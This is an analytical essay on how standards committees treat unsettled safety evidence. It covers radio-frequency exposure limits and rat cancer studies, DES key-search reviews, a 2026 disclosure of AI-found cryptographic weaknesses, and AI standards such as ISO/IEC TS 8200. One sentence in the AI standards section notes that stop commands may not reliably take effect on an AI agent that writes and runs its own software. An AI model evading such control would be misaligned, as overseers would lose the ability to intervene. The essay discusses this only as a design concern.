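| Divide by 10 for people in restricted areas, mostly workers | 0.4 W/kg | Judgement |
| Divide by 5 again for everyone else | 0.08 W/kg | Judgement |
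| Work out which field outside the body produces that absorption | Depends on frequency | Calculation |

The committee is fairly open about this. It describes the extrapolation from animals to people as a "decision", calls the choice of a safety factor "generally an arbitrary process", and says the factor partly reflects "value judgments from all stakeholders". Experiments on hungry rats could not show which factor is right. If the committee had applied Bell's old factor of 1,000 to the same animal data, the limit would be 0.004 W/kg, a twentieth of the present one.

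The limit of 0.08 W/kg is probably cautious if heat is the only danger, because people shed heat better than laboratory animals do and losing interest in food is much milder than an injury. But the experiments lasted from a few minutes to a little over an hour, so they measured short-term heat stress, not the effects of decades of exposure. The factor of 50 provides a margin against the harm that the animals showed, but no known margin against a different harm with a different threshold.

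A separate limit covers devices such as phones, which heat only a small part of the body. According to Chou, it is based on cataracts in rabbits exposed at 100 W/kg. Dividing that level by 50 gives a limit of 2 W/kg for the public, averaged over 10 grams of tissue. Until 2005, the committee's limit was 1.6 W/kg over 1 gram, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) still uses. A phone that delivered 3 W/kg to its user's hottest gram of tissue but averaged 1.8 W/kg over the surrounding 10 grams would meet the current IEEE limit but exceed the US legal limit.

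The committee acknowledged that it had little experimental data on people for frequencies above 6 GHz, where radio waves heat mainly the skin. It based the 2019 limits on computer models of heating and called for more research. Its safety factors against skin pain are also smaller in this range, at 10 to 25 for the public. The committee justified this by noting that skin tolerates warming better than internal organs do.

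### What an effect must do to count

IEEE defines an adverse health effect as established when the weight of published evidence supports it, independent laboratories have demonstrated it, and there is "consensus in the scientific community" that it occurs under the stated conditions.

The first two conditions are ordinary scientific caution. If researchers compare exposed and unexposed animals for a hundred kinds of tumour, and the exposure has no effect, about five comparisons will still look significant at the usual 5% level. A committee that lowered its limit after each such result would soon have a limit that no transmitter could meet, without protecting anyone. The committee also complains of experiments with poor controls, badly measured exposures and faulty statistics, and other laboratories have failed to reproduce many reported effects.

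Unlike the first two conditions, the third always excludes an unsettled claim, whatever the size of the possible harm. Suppose there were a one-in-five chance that exposure at the limit caused a tumour in one person in 10,000. In a country of 300 million people exposed at that level, the expected number of tumours would be 6,000. A committee that waits for consensus would count that risk as zero, whereas a government that considered it might decide to act, or to tolerate it because of the benefits of mobile phones.

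The word "adverse" also excludes some effects that scientists accept. Some people hear clicks or buzzing when strong microwave pulses reach the head, and the committee does not try to prevent this. It counts pain as adverse, but not a feeling of warmth or "changes in subjective feelings of well-being". Some of the fatigue in the Soviet reports would therefore fall outside the definition even if everyone agreed that radio waves had caused it.

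### How the 2019 edition used the research

For the new edition, the committee set up 16 groups to review the scientific literature by topic. It then narrowed the revision to frequencies from 6 to 300 GHz. There was new research in that range, and the committee thought other organisations' reviews had already confirmed the limits below it. In a footnote, it acknowledged that its own review of high-frequency research from 2003 to 2017 "remains ongoing".

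Mobile phones and Wi-Fi worked almost entirely below 6 GHz in 2019, so for the most disputed exposures the committee relied on its 2005 edition, whose literature search had ended in December 2003, and on other bodies' conclusions. The 2005 edition ran to 250 pages and cited 1,143 references, but some of the largest studies of phone users and animals came later.

Using other people's reviews saves work and can catch mistakes, provided that the reviewers are independent. Chou cites a collection of 70 statements by governments and expert panels from 2010 to 2018, but it is hard to tell how many separate judgements these represent. If a health agency calls phones safe because they meet IEEE's limits, and IEEE then counts that statement as confirmation of the limits, the statement adds no independent support for them.

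The committee summarises its reasons in the standard's introductory clause and gives the details in informative annexes. Annex A describes the revision process, Annex B explains the limits, and Annex C summarises research on cancer and other effects. ISO's vibration committee put tentative numbers in its annexes, and others later used them for legal purposes. Because the radio-frequency standard sets its numbers in the binding text and leaves the doubts to annexes and footnotes, a manufacturer can comply fully without reading about the doubts.

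The longest of these footnotes is about cancer. The committee wrote that it knew of studies linking cancer to radio-frequency fields, and that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), had classified the fields as possibly carcinogenic. It then cited WHO's statement that no adverse health effects of mobile phones had been established, and concluded that it needed to address only heating and nerve stimulation.

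The strength of the claim varies from page to page. In its scope, the committee promises protection against established effects, and in the introduction it calls harm from long-term exposure at the permitted levels "unlikely". In Annex B it states that the risk below the public limits "has not been confirmed by scientific evidence". On the legal pages, IEEE warns that its standards do not guarantee safety or health protection and that it does not check the soundness of the judgements in them. In the May 2019 talk, Chou called low-level effects "speculative" and "inappropriate for standard setting". In response to the charge that the standards do not protect people, Chou said that expert groups worldwide agree that they do. The qualifications are missing from the talk, much as Salter's account of mandated science would predict.

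### Fifty-eight voters and no count

The committee belongs to IEEE ICES, which had more than 209 members from 27 countries in 2014. Anyone may join the subcommittees that draft the limits. Critics object that people with ties to the military and the wireless industry play a large part in the work. Chou, for example, used to direct Motorola's research on electromagnetic exposure. The committee also drew on a 2010 workshop on heating that two mobile industry associations co-sponsored with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

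Such ties do not show that anyone distorted the evidence, and people who can measure the energy a phone deposits in the head often work for phone manufacturers. But IEEE lists the participants without their employers, so readers cannot check whether the process balances interests as it is supposed to.

The ballot record lists 58 voters but not how each of them voted. Thirteen of them also appear in the list of people who prepared the standard or voted on it in the technical committee. The draft must have met IEEE's 75% approval threshold, but a reader cannot tell whether approval was 76% or unanimous, or whether any opponent raised the question of long-term exposure.

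### The same numbers without a ballot

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) arrived at nearly the same limits in a very different way. It is a small commission of scientists who elect their own successors and may not work for industry. In its 2020 guidelines, it treated a rise of 1°C in body temperature as potentially harmful, linked this to an absorption rate of about 4 W/kg, and divided that rate by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. Its limits protect against "substantiated" effects, and this test is much like IEEE's.

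ICNIRP, which excludes industry employees, chose the same numbers as the IEEE committee, and this is evidence against the idea that industry votes produced the American limits. The agreement is weaker evidence that the numbers are right, because the two sets of limits are not independent. The IEEE committee changed several details to match ICNIRP's draft, including the frequency at which it stops using SAR. The two bodies also share experts, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. Akimasa Hirata, whose group produced much of the modelling behind the limits above 6 GHz, helped prepare the IEEE standard and was listed as an ICNIRP speaker at a joint workshop in June 2019.

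Some countries have added stricter limits as a precaution. Switzerland applies limits like ICNIRP's wherever people can be, and also caps the field from each mast at 4 to 6 volts per metre (V/m) in places such as homes and schools. ICNIRP's corresponding value at many mobile frequencies is 61 V/m. Power rises with the square of the field, so 6 V/m is about 1% of the power at 61 V/m. Italy also used 6 V/m for such places until 2024, when it raised the value to 15 V/m.

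The Swiss arrangement keeps the scientific claim separate from the precaution. The government can accept that nobody has established harm below 61 V/m and still decide that people should not live with avoidable exposure close to that level, without claiming that harm has been proved at 7 V/m. The cap may have a drawback, though, because phones transmit at higher power when the signal is poor. Chou cites measurements of 3G phones that could transmit 125 milliwatts but mostly used about 0.1 milliwatts. If a strict cap on masts leaves a neighbourhood with a poor signal, residents' heads may absorb more energy from their phones than they would have from a stronger mast.

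### The rat studies

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which tests suspected hazards for the US government. It exposed rats and mice to two common types of phone signal, GSM and CDMA, for about nine hours a day over two years and published its final results in 2018. The table shows how many of the 90 male rats in each group had malignant schwannomas of the heart, a rare tumour of the tissue around nerves.

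| Whole-body exposure | GSM signal | CDMA signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared control group) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 W/kg | 2 | 2 |
| 3 W/kg | 1 | 3 |
| 6 W/kg | 5 | 6 |

The NTP called this "clear evidence" of carcinogenic activity in male rats. It also found some evidence of brain and adrenal tumours in the males, but no comparably clear effect in female rats or in mice. If the CDMA signal had done nothing and all the rats had lived equally long, the chance that all six tumours would fall in the 6 W/kg group rather than the control group would be about 1.4%. But the researchers examined many organs in two species, both sexes and two signals, so some results this unlikely would turn up by chance.

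Only 28% of the male control rats survived to the end of the study, compared with 50% to 68% in the exposed groups that Chou showed, so the controls had less time to develop tumours. The exposed rats' longer survival is also odd if the exposure caused cancer, although the tumours were too rare to affect survival much.

The IEEE committee said it would consider the final NTP reports in a future revision. It also cited ICNIRP's objection that the exposures were far above the permitted levels. The highest was 75 times the public limit, so the objection is relevant to estimating the risk from an ordinary phone, but it is a less convincing reason to disregard the study. Toxicologists normally use high doses to find hazards, and two of the three NTP exposures were below the committee's own starting point of 4 W/kg, which is 50 times the public limit.

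Accepting the finding would not necessarily lower the limit. If the committee treated 6 W/kg as the harmful level and divided by 50, it would get 0.12 W/kg, which is above the present 0.08, while starting from 1.5 W/kg would give 0.03. For a carcinogen, many regulators would use a larger factor or assume that some risk remains at any dose. The limit would again depend more on judgement than on the tumour counts.

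The Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a second large study in 2018. The institute exposed rats to a weaker field, like that from a mast, for 19 hours a day from before birth until they died. It reported more heart schwannomas in males at the highest exposure, roughly 0.1 W/kg, which is close to the public limit. There were three cases among about 200 animals, compared with none among about 400 controls.

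The NTP said in 2024 that it planned no more work on the subject. Laboratories in Japan and South Korea took on a partial repeat of its study, using male rats and a single exposure of 4 W/kg. Finding no tumours in a study of this modest size would still leave some doubt. If the true rate of this tumour in exposed rats were 4%, a group of 70 would have none about 6% of the time.

### Two reviews for WHO

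WHO commissioned a set of systematic reviews, including one of cancer in people and one of cancer in animals. The reviewers rated the certainty of each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. They set an initial rating based on the type of study, lowered it for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small numbers, and could raise it for a strong effect or a clear relationship with dose. A high rating means new studies are unlikely to change the conclusion for the population studied, so high certainty about an effect in male rats does not imply high certainty about the same effect in people.

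The human review, led by Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency, appeared in 2024 and covered 63 articles. It concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer. For glioma, a common type of brain cancer, users had 1.01 times the risk of non-users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.13. Glioma affects about 6 in 100,000 people each year, so even the top of that range would mean less than one extra case per 100,000 people each year.

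The animal review, led by Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern, appeared in 2025 and covered 52 studies. It found high-certainty evidence that radio-frequency exposure increased gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats. That rating depends heavily on the two studies from 2018, so any doubts about their survival rates and small numbers also apply to the review.

Critics of the human review argue that combining light and heavy users can hide a risk to the heaviest. In the 13-country Interphone study, published in 2010, the tenth of users with the most call time had 40% higher odds of glioma, but regular users overall had 19% lower odds. Phones are unlikely to prevent brain cancer, so the lower odds suggest bias, which may also have affected the result for the heaviest users. IARC relied partly on this evidence when it chose "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011. Its advisers made a new evaluation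 a high priority in 2019.

Some of the same critics belong to the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields, a group that wants stricter limits. The group wrote to congressional leaders and the FCC in May 2026, according to North Texas e-News, about a new paper by Ronald Melnick and Joel Moskowitz, who argue that exposure limits do not account for the cancer and reproductive effects found in animals. Melnick helped design the NTP study, and Karipidis has served on ICNIRP, so both sides include people assessing work close to their own.

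Two independent laboratories have reported the same rare tumour in male rats, although at very different exposures, and a review for WHO rates the evidence highly. These findings arguably meet the first two conditions of IEEE's definition. They clearly fail the third, scientific agreement, because other qualified scientists find the results unconvincing or irrelevant to people. "No established effect" is therefore accurate as a report that scientists have not agreed. It is also a decision about how to act without agreement, and the definition presents that decision as part of the science.

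Readers would learn more from certainty ratings than from the phrase "no established effect". A committee could write that there is moderate evidence that phones do not cause brain cancer in people, contested evidence of tumours in male rats at higher exposures, and little evidence on some other outcomes. It could then defend 0.08 W/kg as a reasonable choice given this evidence. The limit might stay the same, but a country that wanted more caution would know which part of the reasoning it was rejecting.

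### The FCC and its 1996 limits

The FCC adopted its exposure limits in 1996, drawing partly on an earlier edition of C95.1. It later opened an inquiry into whether to change the limits, including for children, and whether to add precautions or revise how it tests devices. It received more than 1,000 comments and closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing anything, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021). Two campaign groups, Environmental Health Trust and Children's Health Defense, challenged the decision in court.

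The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, ruled in August that the FCC had not given a reasoned explanation for its view that the limits protect against harms other than cancer. One judge dissented in part. The FCC had relied on brief assurances from the FDA, and the majority found that these stated conclusions without enough explanation. The majority accepted the FCC's treatment of the cancer evidence, including the rat studies.

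The court objected to the FCC's reasoning. Next TV's *CHD Legal Win Emboldens Push to Halt 5G Rollout* noted that the court did not decide whether the science supports the limits. According to the excerpts in NATOA's *DC Circuit Decision in RF Case*, the court found that several of the FCC's other conclusions depended on the premise that exposure below the limits "causes no negative health effects", and that they failed too because the FCC had not given a good explanation for it. The court told the FCC to justify its testing procedures and to address children, long-term exposure, the spread of wireless devices and effects on the environment.

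Nearly five years later, Environmental Health Trust was still asking the FCC to comply. Dreid (2026) reported the group's latest request on 1 April in *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*. By then, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had chaired Children's Health Defense when it sued, was the US health secretary and had called for research on phone emissions.

On 30 September 2026, the FCC voted to cut back environmental reviews of broadband projects substantially, Law360 reported in *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects*. Under the existing rules, as described in the FCC's draft order, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), exceeding the exposure limits was one of the few circumstances that normally required an applicant to prepare an environmental assessment. A mast that stayed within the 1996 limits generally needed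 no assessment of its radio emissions, unless someone petitioned for one and persuaded the FCC that the effects might be significant.

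## Whether periodic review catches up with new evidence

The FCC's limits date from 1996, and safety limits often stay in force after the evidence behind them is outdated. Committees that act before the science is settled usually say that their text is provisional and that they will review it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a good test of that defence. When critics said in the 1970s that its keys were too short, American officials promised to review it every five years, and they did so more or less on schedule. Both sides also knew that the standard would become unsafe once an affordable machine could try every key.

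### The dispute over 56 bits

DES scrambles data with a secret key of 56 bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The number of possible keys is:

2⁵⁶ = 72,057,594,037,927,936, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶

An attacker who has some encrypted data and the matching original can try one key after another until one fits. On average, the attacker has to try half the possible keys. Each extra bit in the key would double the work.

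In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine to search every key would cost about $20 million. It would have a million chips at $10 each, and power supplies and other parts would double the price. If each chip tested a million keys a second, the machine would finish in about 20 hours and find a typical key in ten. Spread over five years of use, the machine's price would come to about $5,000 for each key found. Critics expected the price of such a machine to fall tenfold every five years.

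The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, had already heard the $20 million figure at a workshop in September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the replies. An earlier workshop had estimated at least $72 million for a machine that would not be ready until 1990 and would probably not work. One participant guessed $200 million and said nobody would ever build it. The workshop concluded that 56 bits were "adequate at present" for business, that a longer key would be safer, and that work on a replacement should continue. Ruth Davis, who ran the NBS institute responsible for DES, told the participants that DES would automatically be reviewed every five years.

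NBS gave Diffie and Hellman much the same answer. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, officials said that DES would resist any practical attack during its expected 15-year life, and that they would check this every five years. The critics replied that encrypted data often stays sensitive for more than 15 years, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used. Even a prompt review could not fully protect sensitive data, because withdrawing DES in 1983 would have protected new messages but not those an eavesdropper had recorded in 1979.

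### Four reviews

At each review, officials asked companies, agencies and the public whether to withdraw the standard, revise it or reaffirm it for another five years.

| Review | What was publicly known about key search | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Diffie and Hellman's $20 million estimate | Reaffirmed without change |
| 1988 | The same estimate, with chips now much cheaper | Reaffirmed without change |
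| 1993 | A detailed design for a $1 million machine | Reaffirmed, with a warning that NIST would consider alternatives |
| 1999 | Three successful public searches | Kept for older systems only |

The 1983 decision was reasonable because DES was only six years old, nobody was known to have built a key-search machine, and nobody had published a mathematical shortcut.

The 1988 review was more contentious. According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, NSA at first refused to recertify DES because it thought that someone was increasingly likely to break it. NSA offered its own ciphers instead. Smid, the NIST manager who led the work on DES's successor, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that these ciphers were secret and available only in hardware. Banks and other users objected that they had no adequate alternative, and NBS kept DES.

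By 1993 researchers had found two mathematical attacks, but each needed roughly 2⁴⁷ blocks of data encrypted with the same key, or more than a million gigabytes. Trying every key was still the practical threat, and it had become much cheaper. The new $1 million design used 57,600 chips, each testing 50 million keys a second, and would have found a key in three and a half hours on average. Per dollar, it was almost 60 times as fast as Diffie and Hellman's machine. The critics had expected costs to fall tenfold every five years, which would have made it about 1,600 times as fast, so either their first estimate was too low or they expected prices to fall too quickly. Officials had some grounds for doubting the $20 million figure in 1977, but this mattered much less in 1993, when many companies and most governments could have paid for the new machine.

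NIST reaffirmed DES anyway. It noted that the algorithm would be more than 20 years old at the next review, in 1998, and said it would then consider alternatives with "a higher level of security". Smid writes that NIST hoped DES would last another five years.

In 1997 a group using thousands of ordinary computers found a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 96 days. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two companies built a machine called Deep Crack, which found one in 56 hours. NIST estimated that the machine cost about $130,000 and would take four and a half days on average to find a key. Deep Crack had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys when it succeeded. Early in 1999, Deep Crack and a network of volunteers' computers together found a key in about half the time Deep Crack had taken alone.

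The fourth review ended in October 1999, more than a year after Deep Crack's success. NIST announced that it could "no longer support the use of single DES for many applications". It told agencies to use Triple DES in new systems and encouraged them to move old ones to it. NIST published the replacement cipher, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES on 19 May 2005. The standard had lasted 28 years, nearly twice its planned life, including almost seven years after Deep Crack.

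The 1993 decision to reaffirm DES is the hardest to defend, because NIST already had a stronger option. NBS and the IBM team that designed DES had known since the 1970s that users could apply the cipher three times with different keys. This takes about three times as much computing, but it raises the key length to 112 or 168 bits. NIST could have recommended triple encryption for new systems in 1993, as it did six years later, and let existing equipment use single DES until it wore out.

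The reviews had some effect, since users learned from the 1993 notice that a replacement was coming. According to NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, serious planning began in 1996, and NIST asked for comments on draft requirements in January 1997, before anyone had publicly found a DES key. But that planning began 20 years after the 1976 workshop recommended continuing work on a replacement.

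### Why reviews tend to confirm

Every confirmation of DES made the next one more likely. By the early 1990s, banks around the world were using it to protect card PINs and transfers, and most commercial encryption products in the United States included it. Smid reports that organisations with a lot of DES equipment usually supported keeping the standard "unless a major weakness could be clearly identified". Supporters have to persuade others that a design is safe before it is adopted, but at a review the burden of proof falls on critics, who have to show that it is dangerous enough to justify replacing equipment that still works.

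Reviewers also need a replacement before they can withdraw a standard such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In April 1993 the US government proposed a successor, a secret cipher called SKIPJACK with an 80-bit key, built into a tamper-resistant chip. The government would have held the means to recover each user's key, which agents could use with a court order. Manufacturers thought foreign customers would refuse to buy such products, and in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery system. After that, anyone who wanted to withdraw DES had to explain what banks should use instead.

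Smid describes NIST's cryptographers in the 1990s as a small group whose work on algorithms the institute did not consider one of its significant functions. The same few people had to defend the old standard, assess attacks on it and plan its successor.

ISO and IEC committees face similar pressures, and confirming a document is much less work than revising it. Under ISO/IEC's 2026 rules, a committee can confirm a document with a single decision and a new date. To revise it, the committee has to start a project with a leader, a working group, target dates and a call for experts, and then take the draft through the ballots. The people who recommend what to do may also have written the text. ISO's 1997 vibration standard stayed in place through several abandoned attempts at revision under a system like this.

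The rate at which committees confirm documents after someone has published serious evidence against them would be a more useful measure than the confirmation rate across all ISO and IEC documents. A high overall rate would not prove that reviews fail, because committees are usually right to confirm specifications such as the pitch of a screw thread.

### Longer gaps between decisions

The stability dates that ISO and IEC will use from May 2027 will make scheduled decisions less frequent. If DES had been an ISO standard under these rules, and the committee had always chosen the longest period allowed, its first stability date would have been the end of 1982. The committee could then have confirmed the standard until 1994, and again until 2006. Deep Crack appeared in 1998, which would have been four years into that second 12-year period.

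A committee can still choose a shorter period or reopen a document early. National Bodies must also have a way to collect feedback from outsiders before each review. Fewer reviews of the thousands of documents that nobody disputes will save effort that committees could spend on the difficult ones.

The rules do not require a committee to reopen a document when new evidence appears, and the quicker procedures offer little help. ISO and IEC issue corrections only for mistakes in the original text, not for information that has since become outdated, and a clarification cannot change any requirement. The fastest remedy for a limit that turns out to be dangerous is withdrawal, which a committee can approve by correspondence in six weeks. Withdrawal leaves users with no standard, and banks defended the encryption standard DES in 1988 because they faced that prospect.

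### Two discoveries in one week

In December 2026, standards bodies and companies changed their plans within days of hearing about new attacks, without waiting for a scheduled review. AI companies had disclosed two sets of findings, one publicly and the other mostly in secret.

The public one concerned two of NIST's new quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM and its counterpart for digital signatures, ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had published research that weakened the mathematics behind both. The company said it had no practical attack but was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reported that using the method would almost certainly take a quantum computer and an almost unimaginable amount of computing power. NIST (2026)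 said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. Other cryptographers could read the research and decide whether they agreed.

They could not do that with the other findings, which affect encryption already in wide use. On 2 December, NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes NSA and two other US agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

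Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

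Several timetables had moved by then, though not all because of these findings:

| Who | Earlier plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems several years from now | Finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| NIST | Existing schedule for retiring older algorithms | A "more aggressive" schedule, still to be published |
| Google Chrome | Accept website certification authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve signature method | Stop on 15 March 2027 |
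| US federal agencies | Complete the move by 2035 | Complete it by 2030, under an executive order issued earlier in 2026 |

Google did not explain its decision, so it is unclear whether the secret findings prompted it. The NSA had also decided before the announcement to require quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases from 1 January 2027.

The recent response looks much faster than the seven years between Deep Crack and the withdrawal of DES, partly because NIST's contest had already produced replacements. NIST had deliberately chosen several so that one failure would not leave everyone exposed. The comparison overstates the improvement, because most of the changes are still plans and outsiders can't tell how long the companies and the government knew about the weaknesses before warning the public.

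Secrecy made the warning harder to use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that the warning affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that protect much of the internet. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government would not name the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it were staying quiet. Soghoian wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and wanted NIST rather than NSA to speak for the government.

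The companies had a good reason to withhold the details. Naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, and organisations can take years to replace an algorithm. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK in full because nobody yet depended on that design. But an ISO committee cannot do much with an unnamed weakness, because a delegate who proposed a revision could not say which standard was unsafe, and opponents could not check the claim.

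### Reopening a document when evidence appears

A committee could state in its document what evidence would trigger a review. In 1977, NBS could have promised to reconsider DES as soon as anyone published a credible design for a machine costing less than $5 million. The 1993 design would have met that test easily. Such a threshold worked for HAWK, whose designers withdrew it after an attack reduced one version's security below NIST's minimum.

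The text should also name who checks the evidence, since outsiders cannot easily verify every attack. A computer-checked proof helps, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that experts may still need to confirm that the theorem describes the real cipher. If the discoverers keep their finding secret, a body such as NIST could publish a test key and ask them to break it without revealing how. This would work only if they had an attack they could run in practice.

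A deadline for responding to new evidence matters as much as the threshold that evidence must meet. In 2026, campaigners were still waiting for the FCC to answer the 2021 court ruling on its exposure limits. An ISO committee could commit to publishing a reasoned decision within, say, six months of receiving qualifying evidence from anyone, including people without their National Body's support. It could still confirm the document, but it would have to explain why the new evidence was not enough.

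Someone also has to keep looking for problems. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a halt on AI companies' cryptographic research and proposed rules for future work. A long halt would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make defenders less likely to find the next weakness before an attacker does.

Thresholds for reopening a standard are harder to write for health risks. A committee that sets a solvent limit of ten parts per million could agree to reopen it if two independent studies, with measured exposures, found nerve damage at or below that level. But the evidence might build up through a dozen small studies, none of which met that test. The committee would still need scheduled reviews to catch this, and for a disputed limit they should come well before the 12 years that ISO and IEC now allow.

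## How AI standards have treated open safety questions so far

Committees that write AI standards have less settled science to work with than the committees on vibration or radio waves, and the technology changes while they draft. Engineers cannot predict a large model's behavior from its design, and many of the tests they use instead give different results when someone rewords a question. So far the committees have mostly set rules for how developers should work and have left open how safe the finished system must be.

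ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. A separate European committee writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and the way those standards handle unsettled safety claims has legal consequences.

### A standard for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a full International Standard with binding requirements, but they apply to how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, choose controls and audit itself. A normative annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Informative annexes describe possible objectives and sources of risk.

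The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer decides that its model may answer at most 1% of dangerous requests in testing, and another allows 10%. Both could be certified if they followed the required process and showed an auditor the records. The certificate is evidence that the company looked for risks and acted on what it found. It contains no measurement of the model, and the company has to identify for itself any risk that researchers do not yet understand.

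This is reasonable to standardise when nobody agrees on a test, because a duty to keep records or investigate incidents is useful whichever researchers turn out to be right. But a buyer who sees "ISO" on a developer's website could easily mistake the certificate for a judgement about the product.

### Functional safety and control

ISO and IEC are more open about what engineers do not know in their work on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a saw when a hand comes near. Under the established standards, engineers are expected to specify what the control system must do and then check that it does so. A neural network learns from examples, so there may be no complete specification to check it against.

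ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report from January 2024, sorts AI techniques into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technique under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the technique the properties it needs.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify such methods either.

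A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in class I. The committee also distinguished techniques by how they are used. A neural network might determine when a factory robot has to stop, or it might only plan the robot's movements while an ordinary light barrier cuts the power if someone steps too close. In the second case, people's safety depends much less on understanding the network.

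Class III is useful because it lets engineers record that no adequate method exists, which is more informative than saying that no harm has been established. But a Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so a manufacturer that puts its technique in class III does not have to do anything about it.

The planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI, could change that. The Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the series among the standards under development. The committee plans one part with requirements, which a Technical Specification can contain, and two more with guidance and examples. It is therefore moving from description to requirements in two steps, which seems sensible while the field is still working out its methods.

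ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), already a Technical Specification, covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another outside agent can intervene in an automated AI system. It provides a framework for observing the system's state, moving it to another state, transferring control, and checking that all this works. It also covers the time and other resources a transfer takes and how to handle uncertainty during it. When an automated vehicle hands control to its driver, for example, the driver needs time to look up and understand the traffic, and the designers have to allow for a driver who does not respond.

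The specification does not set one handover time for all systems, since a few seconds may be too long in a car but acceptable in a warehouse. Its approach works best when engineers can tell what state a system is in and a stop command reliably takes effect. These assumptions are fair for most machinery but harder to make about an AI agent that can write and run its own software, and a framework for transferring control does not show that they hold.

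SC 42 has also turned to newer systems. The Luxembourg list includes projects on the quality of generative AI's output, on evaluating language processing systems and, in ISO/IEC TS 25568, on addressing the risks of generative AI. IEEE is working on criteria for evaluating large language models under project P3419. However, relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement, according to a NIST finding quoted in Lane's (2026) contractor report for the institute, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*. None addressed how to monitor the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

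### How a European standard acquires legal force

The AI Act sets requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other aspects of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The requirements are broad. For example, a system's accuracy must be "appropriate", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators expected standards writers to supply the technical detail.

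A European standard gets its legal effect in several steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act it asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies comment and vote in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
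4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to disprove conformity. Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to show that their own method meets the requirements. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

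If a committee writes a weak test for robustness and the Commission cites it, passing that test becomes the easiest way to sell a product legally, and anyone who doubts the test has to show that it is inadequate. The Commission checks drafts before citing them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then available, and seven Commission representatives were registered as observers in JTC 21. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it could not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text was properly developed and matched the law.

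### One finished standard

JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission asked for a new text because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the Act's requirements. A management standard can help a company pursue its own objectives, whereas the Act's requirements exist to protect people's health, safety and rights. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning.

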